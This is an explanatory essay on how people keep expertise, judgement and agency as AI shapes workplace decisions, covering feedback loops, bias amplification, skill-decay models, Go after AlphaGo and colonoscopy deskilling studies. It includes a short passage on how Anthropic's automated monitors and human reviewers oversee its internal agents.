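# Human–AI co-evolution: how people keep expertise, judgement and agency when AI shapes decisions at work

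## The question and the background it needs

In human–AI co-evolution, people and AI systems repeatedly change each other. At work, staff making ordinary decisions adapt their habits to the drafts, rankings and recommendations that AI systems give them, and developers adapt the systems to what staff do with the output. The question is whether, as this continues over years, the people who still formally make the decisions keep their skill and judge for themselves, and how much say they really have.

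An insurance claim shows where AI comes in. A pipe bursts in a flat, the tenant claims £9,000 for the kitchen, and a claims handler at the insurer has to pay, refuse or offer something in between. Her name goes on the letter. AI can enter her work at six points:

- Gathering facts: a system reads the policy, the photographs and the plumber's report, and gives her a one-page summary.
- Stating the problem: it labels the file "gradual leak, possible exclusion", where she might have written "burst pipe".
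- Proposing options: it lists refusal, half payment and a surveyor's visit.
- Recommending: it marks refusal as the best of these.
- Drafting the reasons: it writes the letter that explains the refusal to the tenant.
- Acting: it sends the letter and closes the file.

The early points can matter as much as the late ones. If the summary leaves out the plumber's remark that the joint failed suddenly, the handler can reason correctly and still refuse a valid claim.

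### Three kinds of system

A predictive model gives each new insurance claim a score, such as a 0.82 probability of fraud. Engineers fit the model to thousands of past claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows. It does not write text or take action. The insurer chooses a threshold above which someone looks at the claim more closely, and the handler weighs the score against the rest of the file, often without knowing the reasons for it.

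A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, produces text in reply to a request. Developers first train the underlying model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer usefully. The assistant can summarise a file, suggest a decision or draft a letter for a claims handler. Its prose reads well even when the content is wrong, so the handler has to check it, and nothing happens to the claim until she acts on the text.

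An agent carries out steps itself. Developers connect a language model to tools (an email account, the claims database, the payment system) and run it in a loop. The model picks a step, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step, until the job is done or somebody stops it. The handler may not see any of this until the end, when she can only approve the outcome or undo it.

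Commercial products mix the three, and an agent may well use a fraud model's score. For the handler, the three differ in how much of the file she still has to read. With only a score, she has to read nearly all of it, while an agent may leave her nothing to read.

### Performance with and without AI

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does a comparable task with AI removed. The first can rise while the second falls, as in this invented record of one handler's correct decisions per 100 claims:

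- January: 84 with the assistant, 80 without it.
- December: 93 with the assistant, 71 without it.

Her employer will normally know only the 84 and the 93, because nobody tests her without the assistant. The pattern arises because the vendor improves the assistant and she gets better at using it, while she assesses fewer claims on her own. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) interviews Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, about software developers. He describes a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning", in which people perform at a high level with skills they borrow from the AI and do not develop themselves. Lenharo also reports a drop in unassisted performance among experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, though other researchers dispute the cause.

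Judged by average accuracy, the employer in the example is better off in December than in January unless the assistant is out of service for at least half of all claims. If it is out of service for a share *p* of claims, the handler gets 93(1 − *p*) + 71*p* claims right per 100 in December, against 84(1 − *p*) + 80*p* in January, and the two are equal when *p* is one half. Hardly any firm would keep a system that was down that often. Any concern about the 71 therefore needs a reason other than average accuracy. The claims on which the assistant fails may be harder or costlier than the rest, or a handler who scores 71 alone may no longer notice when the assistant is wrong.

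Psychologists call what she is doing cognitive offloading, which means handing part of the mental work of a task to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a chatbot. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe a trade-off that the psychologists Risko and Gilbert set out in 2016, in which offloading improves performance now but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever the person offloaded. People often decide to offload because of mistaken beliefs about their own abilities, which suggests that the handler is a poor judge of whether she can do without the memory and skill she would lose.

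The evidence on older tools is much more favourable than this account suggests. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which technology use was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Parts of one well-known contrary finding, that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

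The calculator studies are the closer comparison, because the study of older adults concerns impairment in later life and has little bearing on professional skill. But a classroom has a teacher whose job is to make sure pupils practise, and a claims department usually has no one in that role. Margondai and colleagues give another reason why generative AI might not follow the pattern. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative systems take over the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, which seems about right.

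### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The idea that the difficult cases are the ones to worry about is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper by a psychologist, dealt with process plants and drew some examples from the flight deck. It argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates everything he can. The operator must then do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and watch the automatic system so as to take over when it fails.

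Operators who only monitor a process get no practice at controlling it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Yet operators are asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

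Knowledge also depends on use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Bainbridge also pointed out that the firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which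 rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed and does not carry over to an office. Manual operators came in up to half an hour before a shift to get the feel of the plant, but someone who must take over within seconds has no such feel. The claims handler, by contrast, can spend an afternoon on a file and call a colleague. The points about knowledge carry over much better. So does a remark near the end of the paper that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". Bainbridge added that frequent alarms would keep an operator experienced. An assistant that makes many visible mistakes may therefore do less harm to the handler's skill than one that is nearly always right.

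### How far AI has entered organisations

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to more than four fifths, depending on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use. The US Census Bureau has the broadest sample, sending its survey every two weeks to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6 per cent of US businesses using AI in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025.

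Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. Older figures from the same survey, which stood at 7 to 13 per cent in September 2025, therefore cannot serve as a baseline for the new ones.

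According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That is about double the Census share of businesses using AI in nearly the same weeks. The gap is surprising because firms can use AI without paying for it but have little reason to pay for AI they don't use. Most likely the two sources cover different sets of firms.

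Firms also use AI less intensively than adoption rates suggest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

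Goldman Sachs found something similar in August 2026 among 2,473 alumni of its own training programme for small businesses, a group that does not represent small firms in general. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI and 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. The share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent in two years, so use is moving from marketing copy towards decisions. Most AI users (86 per cent) still rely on standalone chatbots, while 18 per cent use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, which covers the same survey.

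AI companies are much further along. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 ("leads"), the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It put over 90 per cent at AL3 ("collaborates") or above in August, and none at AL5.

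Anthropic reported these figures about itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Its own model, Claude, examined how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to want a high number.

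The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a later outside check, an 11-week investigation by the independent research organisation METR. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of AI as a research assistant. This estimate measures pace, so it does not confirm the 26 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

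Still, other disclosures by the company are consistent with staff supervising more than they make. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Raj adds that about 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The human reviewers therefore depend on automated monitors, much as Bainbridge's operator depended on the alarm.

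Her point about later generations may also have a parallel in Anthropic's technical hiring. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025, while hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. The total number of technical hires grew over the period, and Anthropic warns in its report that much of what it does would not transfer to the wider economy.

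### Expertise, judgement and agency

Expertise is what a person knows and can do in her work, including without AI. Judgement is how she weighs evidence to reach her own conclusion, even after an AI system has offered one. Agency is her capacity to set goals, choose for her own reasons and change the outcome.

Evidence about expertise, judgement or agency does not settle the other two, because a person can have one without the others. A handler with twenty years' experience can assess claims very well without AI and still approve a wrong recommendation late in the day with sixty files open. Her colleague may spot the same error but have no means of stopping a payment that an agent has already released. Their manager may never have assessed a burst pipe, yet she decides whether the department uses the system at all. A test without AI would miss the first handler's problem, and a test with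 mistakes planted in the AI's advice would miss her colleague's.

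## What co-evolution means and when it occurs

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025) defines co-evolution as a process in which "humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other".

Human–AI co-evolution is a loop in which people's choices become data used to retrain a system, and the retrained system shapes later choices. On a music service, for example, listeners play what the service suggests, and the service records the plays as evidence of their taste and bases its next suggestions on that record.

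Pedreschi and colleagues built this account around recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or routes to users of online platforms. They chose recommenders because these are everywhere online and affect choices instantly. They contrasted them with tools for specific tasks, such as medical diagnostic support, which are closer to most AI used at work.

Some of the account still applies. An insurer's software can log what it recommended and what the handler did, much as a platform logs suggestions and clicks. But a platform has millions of users and can retrain its system with little human oversight, while an insurer may have forty handlers, and someone must decide that retraining is worth the cost. A listener who plays a song to the end also gives some evidence that she likes it, whereas a handler's refusal of a claim is no evidence that the refusal was right, so engineers who treat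 handlers' decisions as correct answers train the system on the handlers' mistakes too.

Even on platforms, researchers know little about how the loop behaves over time. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know how often companies retrain their recommenders. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) attributes many contradictory findings to differences in datasets and methods.

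### Influence in one direction or both

Suppose the handlers start to write refusals in the assistant's phrasing while the assistant stays the same. AI has then influenced people, but they haven't influenced it. If the vendor instead tunes the assistant on letters that handlers wrote before any of them had used AI, only the assistant has adapted. Mutual change begins when the vendor tunes it on letters that handlers wrote with its help, because those letters already reflect its influence.

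Staff and an AI assistant co-evolve only if the assistant would have turned out differently had the staff responded to it differently. Both can change in the same year without this feedback loop. For example, a vendor may release a new version because a competitor did, just as staff become quicker with the old one.

Staff can change the AI they work with in at least four ways:

- Retraining on staff decisions: engineers use the handlers' past decisions as the answers a model should reproduce.
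- User ratings: handlers mark drafts as good or bad, and the vendor trains the next version to produce more of what users liked. One department's ratings count for little if the vendor pools them with everyone else's.
- Configuration and purchasing: a manager rewrites the assistant's instructions, moves the threshold on the fraud score or buys another product.
- Redesign of the workflow: the insurer changes what the system does and what people still do. If handlers accept nearly every recommendation, a manager may let the system close small claims by itself.

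Retraining copies the handlers' judgement directly, including their errors. Configuration and workflow changes go through a manager, who could notice a problem. However, she will probably look at how often handlers accept the recommendations, and a high rate could mean either that the system is right or that nobody checks it any more.

### A bias that settles, grows or shrinks

An example with invented numbers shows why the return path matters. A claims handler refuses 3 more claims in every 100 than she should, so her bias is 3 points. An AI learns from her decisions and doubles any bias in them, so its bias is 6 points. In each round of work, her bias moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's. After one round it is 3 + ¼(6 − 3) = 3.75 points. Her bias after that depends on what the engineers do.

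| What the AI learns from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her decisions, once | 3 | 3.75 | 4.31 | 4.73 | approaches 6 |
| Her latest decisions, every round | 3 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 5.86 | keeps growing |
| Her latest decisions, every round, with three quarters of them checked and corrected | 3 | 2.63 | 2.30 | 2.01 | approaches 0 |

If the AI is fixed, the handler closes a quarter of the gap between her bias and the AI's each round, so her bias never passes 6 points. With retraining, the AI's bias is always twice her current bias, so hers grows by 25% each round. After ten rounds it would be about 28 points, although in practice somebody would notice or she would have no claims left to refuse.

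In general, if the AI's bias is *k* times the handler's and she moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it, each round multiplies her bias by 1 + *w*(*k* − 1). Her bias grows when *k* is above 1 and shrinks when *k* is below 1, while *w* affects only how fast this happens. Telling her to rely less on the AI therefore slows the growth but doesn't stop it unless she ignores the AI altogether.

Correcting the training data stops the handler's bias from growing. If a surveyor checks three quarters of the decisions and corrects the wrong ones, only a quarter of the handler's bias remains in the training data. The AI doubles that to a half, so the handler moves towards an AI less biased than she is. Checking half of the decisions would hold her bias steady. Correcting the handler also works if appeals and complaints remove more than a fifth of her bias each round, which outweighs the 25 per cent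 that the loop adds.

The first two rows of the table match after one round, so a one-round experiment cannot show whether a loop settles or keeps growing.

### What people learn from a biased AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured the separate steps of such a loop. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays, increasing the bias from 3 to 15 percentage points.

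The amplification came from noise in the labels. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as sad. A network that can find no other pattern does best by always giving the more common answer. For an insurer, this suggests that a model will exaggerate the handlers' shared bias most on the kinds of claim where their decisions are least consistent.

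Fifty new participants then judged 300 arrays. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers drifted from 49.9 per cent "more sad" before the interaction to 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks, about three quarters of the way to the network's rate. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no drift. Some participants saw the network's answers labelled as a human's, and others saw human answers labelled as an AI's. Both groups drifted, but less than those who knew they were seeing an AI's answers, so the network's answers and the belief that they came from an AI both contributed.

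In a second experiment, an accurate AI had the opposite effect. 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. People who are picking up a bias from an AI may therefore be unable to report it reliably.

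A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. White men made up 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After participants looked at such pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38 per cent of trials, up from 32 per cent before. That share did not rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on answers from the people it had influenced, so they did not test the growing bias in the second row of the table. Their results do support each half of the loop and fit the first row. They do not know how long the learned bias lasts, and looking at faces for half a second is very different from working on a claim file for an afternoon.

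### Closing the loop in simulations

A feedback loop can go wrong even when every record in it is true. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that forecasts crime from past records to direct police patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries are added to the records used for the next forecast.

The researchers modelled this with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in one district and black balls for those in another. Each day they draw a ball, send an officer to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in the red district and 11 per cent in the black one. Dividing visits in proportion to these rates would send the officer to the black district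 on about 52 days in 100, but in the urn model that district's share of visits tends towards 100 per cent.

With rates this close, that limit is extremely remote. Starting from an even split of many records, the black district's records would have to grow about thirty-billion-fold before it received nine visits in ten. The problem appears much sooner in the researchers' simulation with data from Oakland, California, where the rates differ more and old records gradually count for less. Estimated drug use there justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the busier of two districts, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

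Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police visit one district on 90 per cent of days and another on the remaining days, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second. With this filter, forecasts from PredPol, a commercial program, fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction assumes that discovered and reported crimes track the true rate, which the researchers concede is doubtful.

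An insurer's fraud model has the same structure. Investigators confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate, and the model's score determines which claims those are. To correct for this, the insurer would have to know how likely each claim was to be investigated and also investigate some low-scoring claims.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the whole population of chatbot users. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and stays dominant while the alternatives dwindle. They hypothesise that the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

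The mechanism is double counting. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks, and developers train the next version on conversations like hers. The chatbot then repeats her opinion to her, and she takes it for independent confirmation. In the mathematical model, *n* users keep receiving new but noisy evidence about some quantity. Each user weights the chatbot's stated confidence by *b* relative to her own, and the chatbot weights each user's by *a*. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if *nab* is at most 1, but with probability 1 the estimates fail to do so if it is higher. Values of *a* and *b* just over 0.1 are enough to cross that threshold with 100 users, as are values just over 0.2 in a department of 25 handlers. The model assumes that nobody allows for the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows.

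They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 users. The simulated users consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and after 200 rounds their opinions on each of four disputed topics had clustered near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated users how much to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about real people.

Real usage gave mixed results. The researchers examined more than 800,000 conversations from a year on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. That variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A further test on the heaviest users pointed downwards on all six measures,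 but only two of the results were statistically significant.

A new version could narrow what people write because it answers differently, even if its developers had not trained it on data from earlier users. The downward bends are therefore as consistent with one-way influence from AI to people as with a loop. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the bends occur.

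### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional players of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, got better after AI overtook them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 there were other superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to calculate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than it would have been after the program's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

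Professionals train with the programs but compete without them, so these games measure unassisted performance. The players had also done more than memorise moves. About 40 per cent of their moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when Shin and colleagues excluded those moves. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 per cent of games had diverged from every previously recorded sequence by move 21.

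Players also departed from known sequences earlier, and their new moves became better. Before superhuman programs appeared, a game's first new move scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. They also measured move quality with a program of the kind that players now study, so the index could overrate players who have adopted the program's style.

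*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The early rise coincided with programs that were improving but not yet superhuman, so AlphaGo cannot explain the whole increase. Players now take on more complicated positions, but they still make more errors as fights accumulate, while programs' error rates seem to stay low.

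Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, mapped Go openings since 1600 and found that players in the internet era abandoned some and concentrated on others. According to the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before superhuman AI, which disrupted it only modestly and briefly. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.59 between players' past use of AI feedback and the variety of openings they play as a group. Individuals can improve while the group becomes more alike, which matters when many people get their framing of a problem from the same system.

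Go is good evidence against the idea that strong AI must erode human skill. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops between people and AI, because the programs learn very little from the players. AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves, so human errors did not enter their training. The players were in the same position as the participants who worked with the accurate algorithm. They also find out within hours or days who won, while a claims handler may never hear that refusing a claim was wrong.

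### If the vendor does not retrain

A sceptic could object that many vendors do not retrain their models on a client's decisions. If so, the feedback loop in the workplace would be weak, and "co-evolution" would be a new name for adopting technology.

"Adoption" describes some workplaces well enough. If an insurer buys a fixed assistant and never adjusts it or the work around it, its staff adapt to the assistant without changing it. The staff can still be worse off, since a fixed AI raised the handler's bias from 3 points towards 6, and people can lose skills by relying on a tool that never changes.

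But retraining on a client's own decisions is only one way that past decisions can shape later ones. The insurer can also connect the assistant to its archive of past letters, so that a refusal the assistant drafted in March serves as a precedent in June. The assistant's earlier output then influences its later output without any change to the model. A manager who sees handlers accept 98 per cent of recommendations can drop the second review, after which the handlers get less practice and have less reason to disagree. Their reliance on the assistant grows, though each step looks reasonable to the person who takes it.

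Users can also influence AI through the vendor, though more slowly. Developers may train new versions on conversations and ratings from users in general, which is the loop Qiu and colleagues have in mind. A single department has almost no influence on this training, but the profession as a whole might. The loop is much tighter at Anthropic, because its engineers supervise Claude in the research and development behind its later versions.

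The strength of the feedback loop between people and AI at an ordinary firm is unknown, because neither the experiments nor the simulations followed a workplace through several rounds of change in both. The term "co-evolution" is justified when someone can identify how people's behaviour feeds back into the AI system and show that this changed the system. Otherwise, it is safer to assume that the AI influences people but not the reverse.

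## Losing a skill one already has

Expertise in a task consists of reliable performance and the ability to recognise when a case is unusual. A claims handler with ten years' experience gets most files right. She also notices when a file doesn't fit, such as a "gradual leak" in a flat with two-month-old plumbing, and then slows down or asks someone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly describes clinical expertise as moving between rapid recognition and deliberate checking. Most files are ordinary, so if the handler stopped noticing the odd ones, her average accuracy would hardly change.

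Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, as opposed to never-skilling, in which the person never acquires it. The word also refers to a management strategy of shifting work to less skilled, cheaper staff, so Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, prefer "skill erosion". They count both knowing the rules and knowing how to carry out the work as skill, and either can fade. They consider the loss harmful when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, but not when the skill is no longer needed, such as changing gear by hand in an automatic car.

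Poor results without AI are not enough to show deskilling, because three other changes can produce them:

- Lower effort: the handler could still assess the claim properly, but she has got used to the assistant catching what she misses. Her results should recover as soon as she has a reason to try.
- Lower confidence: she reaches the right answer, doubts it and passes the file to a colleague. If she wrote her answer down first, it would be as good as ever.
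- A different mix of cases: the assistant now handles the simple claims and she gets the difficult ones. On the same files as before, she would score the same.

When she refuses a tenant's valid claim, knowing whether she made too little effort or had lost the knowledge doesn't help the tenant, but her employer needs to know because a warning may restore effort within a day, while lost knowledge can take months to rebuild.

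### A model of practice and decay

Let *K* be a person's skill at a task, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each month she forgets a fraction *d* of her skill. She does a share *u* of her cases without AI, and this practice restores the skill she lacks at a monthly rate of *r* times *u*. Her skill therefore changes by *ru*(1 − *K*) − *dK* each month and settles where the gain equals the loss, at *K* = *ru*/(*d* + *ru*).

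The table uses illustrative rates of *d* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.10 a month, which do not come from data. The handler starts at 0.83, the level she settles at if she does every case herself.

| Share of cases without AI | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (*u* = 1) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One in five (*u* = 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
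| One in twenty (*u* = 0.05) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

At these rates, she loses little skill by handing over the first cases. If she still did half of her cases herself, her skill would settle at 0.71. Going from one in five to one in twenty lowers it much more, although it changes her working week less. The decline is also slow. After three months, a handler who does one case in twenty is almost as skilled as a colleague who does one in five, and the difference would be hard to detect in a study of that length.

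The model treats skill as a single quantity and counts only unaided cases as practice. The research on pilots suggests that both simplifications are doubtful.

### The colonoscopy study in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

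*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Colonoscopies were then done with or without it, depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In the about three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

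Critics have pointed to differences between the two groups of patients. The later group was younger (a median of 59 against 62), which lowers the detection rate, and had a higher proportion of men, which raises it, but the adjustment accounts for both. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out), which would have shown whether the doctors hurried.

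With AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before they had the tool. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers suggest another, that AI made up for only part of the skill it had eroded. If they are right, randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group were already performing below their usual level.

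Another objection, which Margondai and colleagues attribute to critics, is that skill loss is hard to reconcile with two secondary outcomes, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, because neither declined significantly. The point about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak. They fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are rare and tend to be larger, and a doctor who was looking less carefully would probably miss small growths first.

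The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, it fell by 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the best centres.

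If the fall is real, loss of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies without AI. At that share, skill in the model falls from 0.83 to 0.81 in three months, a drop of 3 per cent, whereas the detection rate fell by 21 per cent. The model's rates are invented, but even a doctor who stopped practising entirely would have to lose between 7 and 8 per cent of her skill every month to fall 21 per cent in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when AI is off. That describes lower effort, which would still harm patients but should be easier to reverse than lost skill.

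In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on finding them and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied in the same issue that it had designed its study to generate hypotheses, and that the next step was rigorous trials.

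### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no deskilling. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of their colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse.

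Among the seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after AI was removed. When the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, they found almost no change from before AI to after it (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). This result is less certain than the one for the more experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

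For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss remains possible. The last phase also went on for months, so its average would not show whether the doctors were rusty for the first few weeks and then recovered. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid it little attention and stayed in practice by searching for themselves.

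Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might last only as long as people keep using the tool.

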